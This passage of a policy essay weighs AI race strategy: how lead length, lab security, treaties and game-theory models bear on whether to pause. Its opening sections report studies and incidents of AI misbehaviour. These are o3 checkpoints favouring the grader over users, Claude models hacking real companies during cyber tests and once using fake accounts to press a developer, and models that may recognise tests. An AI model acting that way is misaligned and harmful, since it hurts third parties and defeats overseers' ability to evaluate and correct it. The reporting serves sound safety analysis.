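The researchers did this with versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Changing what the model believed about the grader therefore changed the rate by 78 percentage points late in training, but by only 16 early on.

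Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to favour the grader's preferences more over those of users and developers, although the trend was stronger in some tests than others. In a separate experiment on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in versions trained in cheating on tests.

This is good evidence for the first half of the mechanism in *AI 2027*, in which training for high scores teaches a model to care about the scorer. The late version of o3 is more like Agent-3, which does what looks good, than Agent-4, which has plans of its own. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to gain influence later. The two need different policies, because only the second has a reason to wait to act until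 nobody can stop it.

The experiment also provides little direct evidence about the models people use, which do get safety training. Højmark and colleagues argue that such training may not remove the fault, since a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants will score as well as an honest one. The 9 per cent figure is more encouraging. A developer who can reliably reward honesty may get honest behaviour, at least in situations the grader can judge.

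Models have also misbehaved outside experiments of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. In July it wrote that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The LessWrong post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* criticised this explanation as too generous to a model that may have reasoned its way to a convenient belief. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of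 a narrow task. The September assessment concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had acted recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

This misalignment was different from Agent-4's. Developers have a chance to correct a reckless model that doesn't hide its actions, but these actions were still hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, without finding anything else as serious. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts doesn't give a useful failure rate, because Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything in most of them.

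A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a better idea of the rate. AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). That is harder to put down to carelessness, because the purpose of a fake account is to deceive.

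Anthropic remains fairly optimistic. In August, its *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was both unknown and present in most situations. The report bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, but a model that recognises when people are testing it could undermine more than one of them. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument.

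Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the AISI test, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. If better training was the cause, developers can find a serious fault and repair it within months, which puts alignment in the middle column of the table and gives a national project a chance. If the models recognised the test, Anthropic has the same problem that OpenBrain has with Agent-3, and the improved scores are no reason to hurry. Outsiders would need access to the models and their training to find out which explanation is true.

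## What the size of the lead decides

A developer that needs six months to repair a misaligned AI has to be more than six months ahead of its rivals to still be in the lead when it finishes. Any part of the lead it uses for the repair is no longer available for trying to win.

Aschenbrenner wants a lead long enough to do both. Besides the six-month pause, Situational Awareness suggests moving much of the computing power to alignment research as a way to "cash in" part of it. If L is the lead, D the delay and W the margin that would be decisive, all in months, the plan works when

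L − D ≥ W.

If the United States has a two-year lead, a six-month pause would leave it 18 months ahead. That is enough if a decisive advantage requires a one-year lead, but not if it requires two years, and Aschenbrenner's estimates include both. If the lead is two months, the same pause would leave China four months ahead.

This arithmetic assumes that the rival moves at the leader's pace. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain but progresses only half as fast, mainly because it has fewer chips. At that speed, it would need four months to cover the ground that OpenBrain covered in the last two. OpenBrain could therefore pause for about four months before losing its lead, twice as long as the figure in the committee's debate suggests.

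### The theft and the short lead

In AI 2027, Chinese agents steal OpenBrain's model in February 2027. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers, copy roughly 4 per cent of the model from each, and finish in under two hours. None of the four policies depends on these details. In the substitution test, the theft itself mattered only to the case for lab security. The theft also isn't China's only source in the story, since spies send Beijing the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

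The short lead matters much more, because both the decision to race and the emergency treaty depend on it. Suppose DeepCent were two years behind and everything else stayed the same. The safety team would still want to shelve Agent-4, and its evidence would still be circumstantial. But the company's leaders could agree to shelve it for four months and lose at most a sixth of their lead. A treaty would also be less urgent, because the United States could repair its AI without China's consent and negotiate later.

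A long lead gives leaders time to be careful, but they may not use that time. The AI Futures Project points out that the company and defence officials who make the decision in AI 2027 would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

The close rival could also be American. In a later variant of the scenario, the AI Futures Project puts two American companies one month behind OpenBrain. In that case, a treaty with China would let OpenBrain slow down safely only if American law also bound its domestic rivals. A national project could merge the three companies, but that would concentrate power.

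### What security costs

Aschenbrenner's case for lab security rests on his case for keeping the American lead. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of Situational Awareness, he writes that he most fears the theft of an automated researcher's weights just before the intelligence explosion. Even if China had been far behind until then, it could use the weights to start its own intelligence explosion, and the whole American lead would disappear at once.

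He accepts that security slows research. A lab that works 10 per cent slower than its competitors may lose business, so he doesn't expect labs to tighten security voluntarily. But if every American lab slowed down by 10 per cent, the country would keep most of its advantage instead of losing all of it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on LessWrong, argues instead that security good enough to stop states would slow research a lot, including the safety research the lead is supposed to make time for.

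Whether security is worth the delay depends on the length of the lead. Measures that slow research by 10 per cent delay progress by 2.4 months over two years. For a country with a 24-month lead, they are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of losing the whole lead to theft by more than 10 percentage points (2.4/24). For a country with a three-month lead, they would have to reduce it by more than 80 points (2.4/3). If security slowed research by a quarter, the delay over two years would be six months, twice the three-month lead.

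A government that wants security to protect its lead should therefore start while the lead is long. Aschenbrenner also wants an early start because securing weights requires new hardware and differently designed data centres. The calculation leaves out theft by terrorists or smaller states, which would be a reason for security even if the United States had no lead over China.

### Whether a lead is decisive

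The "win first" plan assumes that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage. Alexander argues for this in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) by comparing superintelligence to the atomic bomb in the early nuclear age. A country with atomic bombs and the will to use them beats any country without them. If Russia hears that America will have the bomb next year, it can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the programme. Once America has the bomb, it has a reason to strike before Russia catches up, as the mathematician John von Neumann wanted it to in 1947. Alexander thinks superintelligence would create the same incentives. If America were three months ahead, China might have to choose between giving up and attacking American data centres, unless the two could make a deal.

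The history also shows that an advantage is decisive only if its owner is willing to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but the Soviet Union still built a bomb because American leaders weren't willing to kill enormous numbers of people to prevent it. Alexander suggests that a superintelligence might be able to change a regime without bloodshed, which would remove that restraint, but this is a further assumption about what the AI can do.

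If Alexander is right about desperate rivals, a longer lead isn't always safer. A two-year lead would give the American side time to fix problems, but it would also give China time to decide whether to attack. Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives for first strikes, and he proposes a late bargain with China partly to avoid a last-ditch attempt at sabotage.

How much power a lead brings also depends on how AI improves. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every developer's AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader's ratio to the others increases.

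A three-month lead that hardly matters a year before the leader's takeoff peaks could matter a great deal a month before. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's research power is inversely proportional to the number of months left until its takeoff peaks, and that the rival will peak three months after the leader. When the leader has 12 months left, the rival has 15, so the leader has 15/12 = 1.25 times the rival's research power. The ratio rises to 6/3 = 2 when the leader has three months left, and to 4/1 = 4 when it has one.

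Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, disputed that the leader could overpower everyone else. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged, even though it also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

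He gave a rough calculation for airborne diseases. Better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a reduction this large would stop even measles from spreading.

The biological weapon is an illustrative detail, so showing that it might fail doesn't change any policy by itself. Buterin argues more broadly that defenders can keep up if they have strong AI too. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug finder, they will find many ways into other people's systems, but if software developers also have one, they can find the bugs before release. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly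 fail.

Buterin concluded that defence is unrealistic when one party gets far ahead of the rest. On this view, a national project that creates a large lead is dangerous because nobody could resist its AI if that AI were misaligned. He still supported transparency rules for labs and slowing AI down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that building one dominant AI is not the only path forward, and that history would probably be messier than his scenario. But he doubted anyone would be able to build the defences. The leading AI could merge with its rivals, drive them out of business or fund only the defensive projects that didn't threaten it. He thought defenders six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least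 one of them had an aligned AI. However, he expected the extra work of alignment to set a company back more than three months.

Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month delay seemed fine, because new physical infrastructure takes years to build. That part of the disagreement is about takeoff speed. Kokotajlo's doubt about who would build the defences is harder to answer. In the race ending, the government trusts the AI and gives it control, so the AI doesn't have to defeat it. A second AI would help only if it was independent of the first and people listened to it. Abram Demski, another participant, added that companies use similar methods and data, so their AIs could go wrong in similar ways.

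If Buterin is right that a year's lead is not decisive between two nuclear powers that both have strong AI, Aschenbrenner's national project would lose its main benefit, and his objection to an early treaty would weaken. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, he contrasts the American and Soviet arms cuts of the 1980s with near-total disarmament. After the cuts, each country still had thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained either side little. If both had cut to almost none, a small secret programme could have overwhelmed the other side. He thinks an AI treaty would be as fragile as near-total disarmament, because a few months' lead would be decisive. Without that premise, the treaty would be more like the 1980s cuts. The slowdown would still have a purpose, since a misaligned AI could do terrible harm without giving any country an advantage.

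### Whether breakthroughs stay secret

A long lead lasts only if rivals can't quickly copy what the leader knows. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected the leading American labs to be years ahead unless they leaked their secrets. They had stopped publishing their best ideas, which he thought would soon be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. He therefore predicted "far more divergence" between labs, between countries, and between private models and open ones, whose weights anybody can download.

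This is one of Aschenbrenner's clearest misses. *How did Leopold do? (2026)*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that he was right about most specifics of the competition with China, including its chips and power supply, but missed that China would innovate independently and that open models would thrive. The AI model Claude did most of the analysis, with prompts and framing from a person. In the comments, someone who keeps a running scorecard put the open Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen about three to six months behind the frontier. A year earlier, Alexander had put the best open models a year or two behind.

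Aschenbrenner expected the gap to widen, but on these estimates it narrowed. Some critics say he predicted that open models would "fade", which overstates what he wrote.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the labs never locked down their secrets, so the exception applies. The case for lab security would then depend on how the rivals caught up.

| How a rival catches up | What could preserve the lead |
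|---|---|
| It steals the weights | Lab security |
| It steals research secrets | Lab security, especially vetting staff and limiting what each of them knows |
| It trains its own model on the answers of a public American one ("distillation") | Restricting access to the model or delaying its release |
| It works out the methods itself | Keeping it short of chips |
| It is another American company | A merger, or a law that binds both |

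The evidence from 2026 points mostly to distillation and independent research, and guarding weights wouldn't stop either. Guarding them would still stop a thief from taking an unreleased model, the theft Aschenbrenner worries about most.

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, contrasts this with nuclear weapons. Governments could control the bomb because it required uranium-235 or plutonium-239, but nobody needs a rare material to copy a file or read a paper. Running the file does take chips, so a country with more of them can stay ahead after a theft that would otherwise end its lead. In *AI 2027*, American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10 per cent, which is why DeepCent stays slow even with a stolen model.

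The United States has been giving away some of its lead in chips. According to Dubach, the Trump administration scrapped a major export rule in May 2025, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China chips equivalent to its H200, subject to a 25 per cent charge on the revenue. Someone who thinks the lead is decisive should find this at least as alarming as poor security at the labs.

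In 2026, a critic of Plan A estimated the American lead over China at about eight months, and wasn't sure whether it would grow or shrink. The estimate is rough, and comparisons between released models can miss what the labs haven't released. An eight-month lead would cover OpenBrain's four-month delay in *AI 2027* with four months left over, or Aschenbrenner's six-month pause with two. The committee would then have a much weaker reason to race, as long as nobody stole the model first.

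How easily rivals can copy a method also affects which transparency measures make sense. Publishing a method shortens the lead only slightly if rivals can rediscover it within months. If it would otherwise stay secret for years, publication could erase most of the lead, and a government would do better to have its own inspectors examine the work confidentially.

### Whether China is racing

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), but he wants to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. In 2024 he thought Beijing probably hadn't yet understood what AGI would mean, but would as the technology improved. Preparing for such an effort is reasonable, but the possibility of one doesn't show that China is already racing.

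*How did Leopold do?* credited Leopold Aschenbrenner with predicting that China would wake up to AGI, but some of its commenters disagreed. One saw no arms race. In his view, China had only labs that distilled other people's models, was years away from a capable chip, and had not launched a state cyberattack to steal weights. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive but had tiny funding compared with American companies. He added that the Chinese government was holding them back by discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to build up Huawei, its national champion.

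Forum comments are weak evidence about a secretive government, and a successful theft might stay hidden for years. The chip policy is stronger evidence, because a government that expected AGI in 2027 would presumably want every chip it could get. Rejecting chips in order to help a domestic manufacturer makes more sense for a country preparing for a long contest. The American record to May 2026 is similar. Dubach found no merger of the labs, no trillions in funding from Congress and no alliance of democracies, although an executive order in November 2025 had used the language of the Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Companies in both countries were competing hard, but neither government acted as if the next two years would be decisive.

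*AI 2027*, which Vance had read, also gives little support to his worry that China would carry on while America stopped. In the scenario's August 2027, China is falling behind and so is interested in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. In October, it joins the governments demanding a pause, though as the weaker side it has selfish reasons for doing so.

If China is not racing, the national project loses its most urgent justification. The United States could slow down under its own laws, without a treaty, as long as those laws covered every American developer. Lab security would still be worthwhile, because a government might want to steal model weights even if it weren't racing.

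### Whether declaring a race starts one

Some critics argue that Aschenbrenner's essays could help create the race they predict. They draw on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares it a threat to the survival of a nation or some other group, and the audience accepts this. The audience will then tolerate measures that ordinary politics would rule out. The number of deaths a threat causes doesn't determine whether it is treated this way. Pollution from a foreign power station might kill more people than a missile would, yet nobody would expect the victims' government to bomb the power station.

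The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to ten cases of possible threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, he argued that great powers tend to fail when they put national survival ahead of humanity's. The attempt to bring atomic energy under international control failed in this way, while the response to the ozone hole largely succeeded.

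The critics' argument applies to the plan to use a lead for safety work. A government that has paid for a huge AI project because it believes the nation's survival is at stake may refuse to pause, however far ahead it is. The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In the late 1950s, American politicians worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union although the United States was ahead.

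Aschenbrenner's best answer is that China will notice AI progress whatever anyone writes about it. He expects trillion-dollar data centres, soaring revenues and the automation of software engineering to alert both the American and Chinese governments. This is a good reason to think some competition was coming anyway.

It doesn't show that the competition would be equally intense without a declared American project. By the spring of 2026, AI had improved enormously and the essays had been public for almost two years, but there was little sign of a Chinese crash programme. An announcement that the American government intended to reach superintelligence first and then dictate terms would give Beijing a new reason to start one. The objection therefore counts mainly against the national project, because labs can improve their security without declaring a race, and a negotiated slowdown would be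 a way to end one.

### Who would want a deal

The AI Futures Project expects China to accept Plan A because it would otherwise fall behind and lose its power. The critic who estimated an eight-month American lead doubted this. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other industries, so its government may not believe that being eight months behind in AI would be fatal. It might therefore see no need for such an intrusive agreement.

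In reply, the plan's defenders conceded that their argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. They added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does. But a treaty needs both sides to want it, and by this reasoning a change in the lead makes one side keener and the other less keen.

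The further ahead the United States believes it is, the more likely it must think disaster is before it will sign an agreement. Suppose the winner of the race gets everything, and there is a probability q that the race ends in disaster for both sides. If the United States thinks it would win 80 per cent of the races that don't end in disaster, racing is worth 0.8 × (1 − q) to it, and it will prefer an equal split only if q is above 37.5 per cent. If it thinks it would win 55 per cent of them, it will prefer the split if q is just over 9 per cent.

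The split can be unequal. If both governments agreed that America would win four times out of five, both would do better with an 80–20 split than by racing, however small the risk of disaster. A deal is harder if they disagree about the odds. If the United States gives itself an 80 per cent chance of winning and China gives itself 60, the two estimates add up to 140 per cent. No split will then satisfy both unless they think racing carries at least a 29 per cent chance of disaster.

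Aschenbrenner would avoid this disagreement by waiting until America has clearly won. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. But this worked mostly with countries that had no bomb, and only after the Soviet Union had built its own. America already had the bomb when it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and the Soviet Union refused to stop working on one while America still had its own. China might respond the same way to an offer from a country about to win.

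Both governments might find it easier to agree now, before either has superintelligence or can be sure of getting it first. Sharing information about their progress could bring their estimates of the lead closer together, but it might also convince the leader that it doesn't need a deal. Evidence that nobody can yet control such an AI would be more useful, because it would raise q for both.

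## How the assumptions combine into a choice

A government that learns its AI may be uncontrollable could seek an agreement with its rival or, if its lead is long enough, pause on its own. Which option is better depends on a combination of assumptions, so testing them one at a time isn't enough to choose between the two. A small model can show which combinations change the answer.

### Racing, pausing and agreeing

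The model is an illustration and does not come from a published source. Its numbers are invented, so the important results are how the options rank and what changes the ranking.

A government leads its rival by L months, and its best lab is about to automate AI research. It can race, pause alone or sign an agreement. The outcome is worth 1 if the first superintelligence is aligned and 0 if it isn't. Racing gives an aligned outcome with probability p₀. Pausing for m months, where m can't be more than L, raises that probability to

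1 − (1 − p₀) × e^(−m/T).

T is the number of months of safety work needed to cut the chance of failure to about 37 per cent of its previous level. If T is 12 and racing has a 60 per cent chance of failure, one year of safety work lowers that chance to 22 per cent and a second year lowers it to 8 per cent.

An agreement holds with probability q and buys 60 months of safety work. If it collapses, the outcome is worth 0.3, because the other side may have been building in secret. The agreement is therefore worth

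q × [1 − (1 − p₀) × e^(−60/T)] + (1 − q) × 0.3.

The table gives the results when q is 0.5 and a government that pauses uses its whole lead.

| Assumptions | Racing | Pausing alone | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ = 0.4, T = 12, L = 3 | 0.40 | 0.53 | **0.65** |
| The same, but L = 12 | 0.40 | **0.78** | 0.65 |
| The same, but L = 12 and T = 60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | **0.54** |
| p₀ = 0.9, T = 12, L = 3 | 0.90 | **0.92** | 0.65 |
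| The same, but a collapse is worth 0.8 | 0.90 | **0.92** | 0.90 |

With a three-month lead, the agreement is a better choice than pausing alone, even though it fails half the time. A twelve-month lead makes pausing alone better, unless safety work takes five times as long to pay off. The value of a pause depends on the lead, L, divided by the time safety work takes to pay off, T, so a three-month lead is as useful as a twelve-month one if safety work goes four times as fast. People who argue about whether the American lead is three months or eight also need an estimate of T.

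In October 2026, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, who served under President Biden, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). With the first row's other numbers, a six-month lead makes pausing worth 0.64 and the agreement 0.65, practically a tie. Sullivan also thought China wasn't ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier". That suggests q is below 0.5, in which case pausing alone is worth more than the agreement.

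If alignment is probably easy, as in the last two rows, a short pause is best, and the agreement's main drawback is the risk that it collapses. When a collapse does little harm, the three options are so close that the choice would depend on considerations outside the model.

### Where the date and takeoff speed come in

The arrival date doesn't appear in either formula. With the other numbers fixed, it affects the choice only through q, which is lower if AGI arrives early because there is less time to build verification tools and negotiate. In the first row, the agreement beats pausing alone if q is above about 0.33. Suppose q is 0.2 if AGI arrives in 2027 and 0.5 if it arrives in 2032. The agreement is then worth 0.44 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, so five extra years change the choice. A delay that raised q from 0.4 to 0.5 would not change it, because both values are above 0.33.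 If p₀ is 0.9, q must be about 0.89 for the agreement to be the better choice, and probably no arrival date would make a treaty that reliable.

Takeoff speed affects three inputs. A slower takeoff gives developers more chances to find faults, which raises p₀. It can also raise or lower T, because AI speeds up safety experiments but not the people who check them. And it makes losing the lead less harmful, so a collapsed agreement does less damage. If p₀ rises to 0.7 and a collapse is worth 0.6, with the rest of the first row unchanged, pausing alone is worth 0.77 and the agreement 0.80, so the agreement's advantage shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03.

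In the model, lab security helps by protecting the lead, L. If a theft cuts the lead from twelve months to three, the value of pausing alone falls from 0.78 to 0.53. A government that can switch to an agreement gets 0.65, so it loses 0.13 instead of the 0.25 it would lose if no agreement were available. With T at 60, the government would choose the agreement whether or not the theft happened, so protecting the lead would add nothing. Security would still keep models away from countries and groups that hadn't signed.

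A national project might lengthen the lead while making the rival less willing to cooperate. Suppose it raises L from 3 to 12 and lowers q from 0.5 to 0.2. If T is 12, the best option improves from 0.65 to 0.78. If T is 60, the best option gets slightly worse, from 0.54 to 0.51, because the reduced chance of an agreement outweighs the nine extra months of lead.

Transparency measures help a government learn which row of the table applies. Suppose it has a three-month lead and thinks p₀ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9. If it can't find out which, its best choice is to pause alone, for an average of 0.73. If inspectors can find out, the government signs the agreement when p₀ is 0.4 and pauses alone when it is 0.9, for an average of 0.79. The inspections are therefore worth having even though nobody knows in advance which policy they will favour.

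### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is any downside to pausing alone while the lead lasts. Without one, a longer pause always improves the result, so a government should use its entire lead to pause, and racing is never the best option for a country with any lead. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that every month of lead will matter for safety, but he wants to keep most of the lead for winning.

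A simple correction is to suppose that each month of pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning by k. If the leader would otherwise be certain to win, and a rival's victory is worth nothing, a short pause is worthwhile only when

k < (1 − p₀) / (p₀ × T).

If p₀ is 0.4 and T is 12, the leader should accept a loss of up to 12.5 percentage points a month. If T is 60 instead, the limit is 2.5 points. If p₀ is 0.9 and T is 12, the limit is less than 1 point. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can therefore reasonably refuse even a brief pause when a rival is close behind. The committee in *AI 2027* has less justification for refusing, because evidence that its AI is lying suggests that p₀ is low.

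The model also leaves out who controls an aligned superintelligence. A dictator's obedient AI scores 1, the same as a democracy's, even though a dictator controlling superintelligence is the danger that worries Aschenbrenner most.

War is also missing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) includes it as one of three risks of racing, along with being overtaken and losing control of the AI. They point out that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could go to war because each believed it was stronger. A government that feared its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might also strike early in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded. Including war would lower the value of racing, but it might also lower the value of an agreement that collapses.

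A real government could also combine the options by pausing first and then negotiating, as the AI Futures Project advised in November 2026. It wouldn't have to decide on the whole pause at the start, because a month of safety work might reveal a lot about p₀.

### When the rival can respond

The rival in the model doesn't react to anything, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) every team chooses how careful to be, knowing that the others are choosing too. Each team has a level of capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams.

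If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ. Say the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so its win would be worth about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as s is no more than

Δ / e.

That is the highest safety level the leader can choose, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, it can choose a safety level of 0.3 if the teams think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and 0.6 if they think it is half as bad. A lead therefore allows more caution here too, but the same lead allows less when the rivals fear each other more. A national project that announces it will dictate terms to China could lengthen the American lead and still reduce how cautious the leader can be.

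Armstrong and colleagues also found that fewer teams usually make the race safer, which supports merging the labs. But by their formulas, more enmity could easily cancel the benefit. In one example, cutting corners matters more than skill, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and known to everyone. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 then have an 83 per cent chance of disaster. Merging them into two teams lowers the chance to 67 per cent, but if the merger also doubles the enmity, it returns to 83 per cent.

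Their most surprising result is that information can be dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and the same range of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent when neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and 83 per cent when both teams know both. This is a reason to be careful about publishing how capable each lab's models are. It is only a weak argument against transparency measures in general, because the teams in the model have no inspectors and no way to reward one another for taking precautions.

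### Turning the race against itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two premises of the case for racing and argues that they undermine it. The first is that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational and know this. The paper quotes Aschenbrenner, among others, for the first premise.

If both premises are true, China has a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeds. China might not attack if it hasn't noticed what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but the data centres are too big to hide. China might also hold off if it expects to win, but then the race is so close that the United States has no spare months for safety. Preventing theft doesn't remove the problem, since China has more reason to attack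 the data centres if it can't steal the technology.

The premises also make losing control more dangerous. An AI powerful enough to defeat every army could also defeat the people who built it. Its advantage would be decisive only if its abilities improved extremely fast, and the faster they improve, the less time there is to learn how to control it. In the small model, someone who thinks losing the race would be catastrophic because takeoff is fast should also choose a lower p₀.

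The last danger remains even if the AI is obedient. The few people who control it would have the same decisive advantage over their own country, and they could use it to end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

This is a good reply to anyone who holds both premises confidently, but it is less effective against someone who merely thinks a decisive advantage is possible and wants insurance. It also doesn't show that racing is irrational, as an example from Katzke and Futerman demonstrates. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. Changing that decision requires lowering the chance that China will build it, which takes an agreement both sides trust.

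Katzke and Futerman argue that such an agreement is possible because the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other will. Their example gives both countries 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round under the usual convention, which would make holding back the better choice in every case.) If π is the chance that the other side holds back, a country should hold back too when

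10π > 2π + (1 − π),

or when π is above one in nine. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect. The low threshold comes from the 10, though, and a government that valued mutual restraint at 3 would need a π of one half.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, calculates how much danger it takes to turn one game into the other. Building alone stops being attractive when the chance of doom exceeds W / (W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The post also shows that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, so fear of a Chinese victory can't by itself make an agreement impossible. Fear still makes each side less willing to trust the other. One commenter added that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning much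 more than a government would.

### Later dates and longer leads

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include AGI's arrival date directly in their model. In each round, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development, and AGI may arrive. Until it does, both countries benefit from their ordinary AI. The further away AGI is, the more these benefits matter compared with the payoff from AGI itself. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a distant date makes cooperation easier to sustain if careful development also brings greater benefits in the meantime.

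Cooperating may well earn less than accelerating before AGI arrives, since companies that accelerate have better products to sell. In that case, a later AGI date makes cooperation harder. Suppose each country expects the shared danger from accelerating to outweigh its better chance of winning by one unit, but accelerating also earns it an extra half unit in every round without AGI. If both countries fix their strategies at the start, cooperation is stable when AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, but when the chance is one in ten, each will accelerate for the earnings. A later date can therefore raise or lower q, and people who expect extra years to help a treaty need to explain what would stop companies from racing for revenue.

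The lead can also work in both directions. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for speed. If two evenly matched countries are in a winner-takes-all race and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the formulas give the following results:

| How bad catastrophe is, compared with how good a safe win is | What the countries do |
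|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times | Each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever the other does |

When one country has a substantial lead (0.2 on the model's scale), it will pause even against a racing rival once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a win is good. The country behind keeps racing until catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad, because it sees a cautious leader as a chance to catch up. So the long lead that makes pausing alone attractive in the small model also makes the rival less likely to pause.

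Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of losing control is rising, citing open letters, polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show that any government is near these thresholds. Roussel and colleagues also recognise that their model treats a country as a single player, although a governing party has to win elections and may prefer a policy that brings benefits sooner.

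### Eight worlds

The game-theory models are mostly about whether countries will cooperate. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Sullivan and Feldman ask what the United States should do if its assumptions are wrong. They consider three uncertainties: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a while, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. They give each two possible answers, which makes eight possible worlds, and suggest policies for every one.

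A new Manhattan Project appears in only one of the eight worlds, the one where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. Even there, Sullivan and Feldman say only that the United States might have to consider it. They also mention a mutual restraint agreement in that world, but expect it to be fragile.

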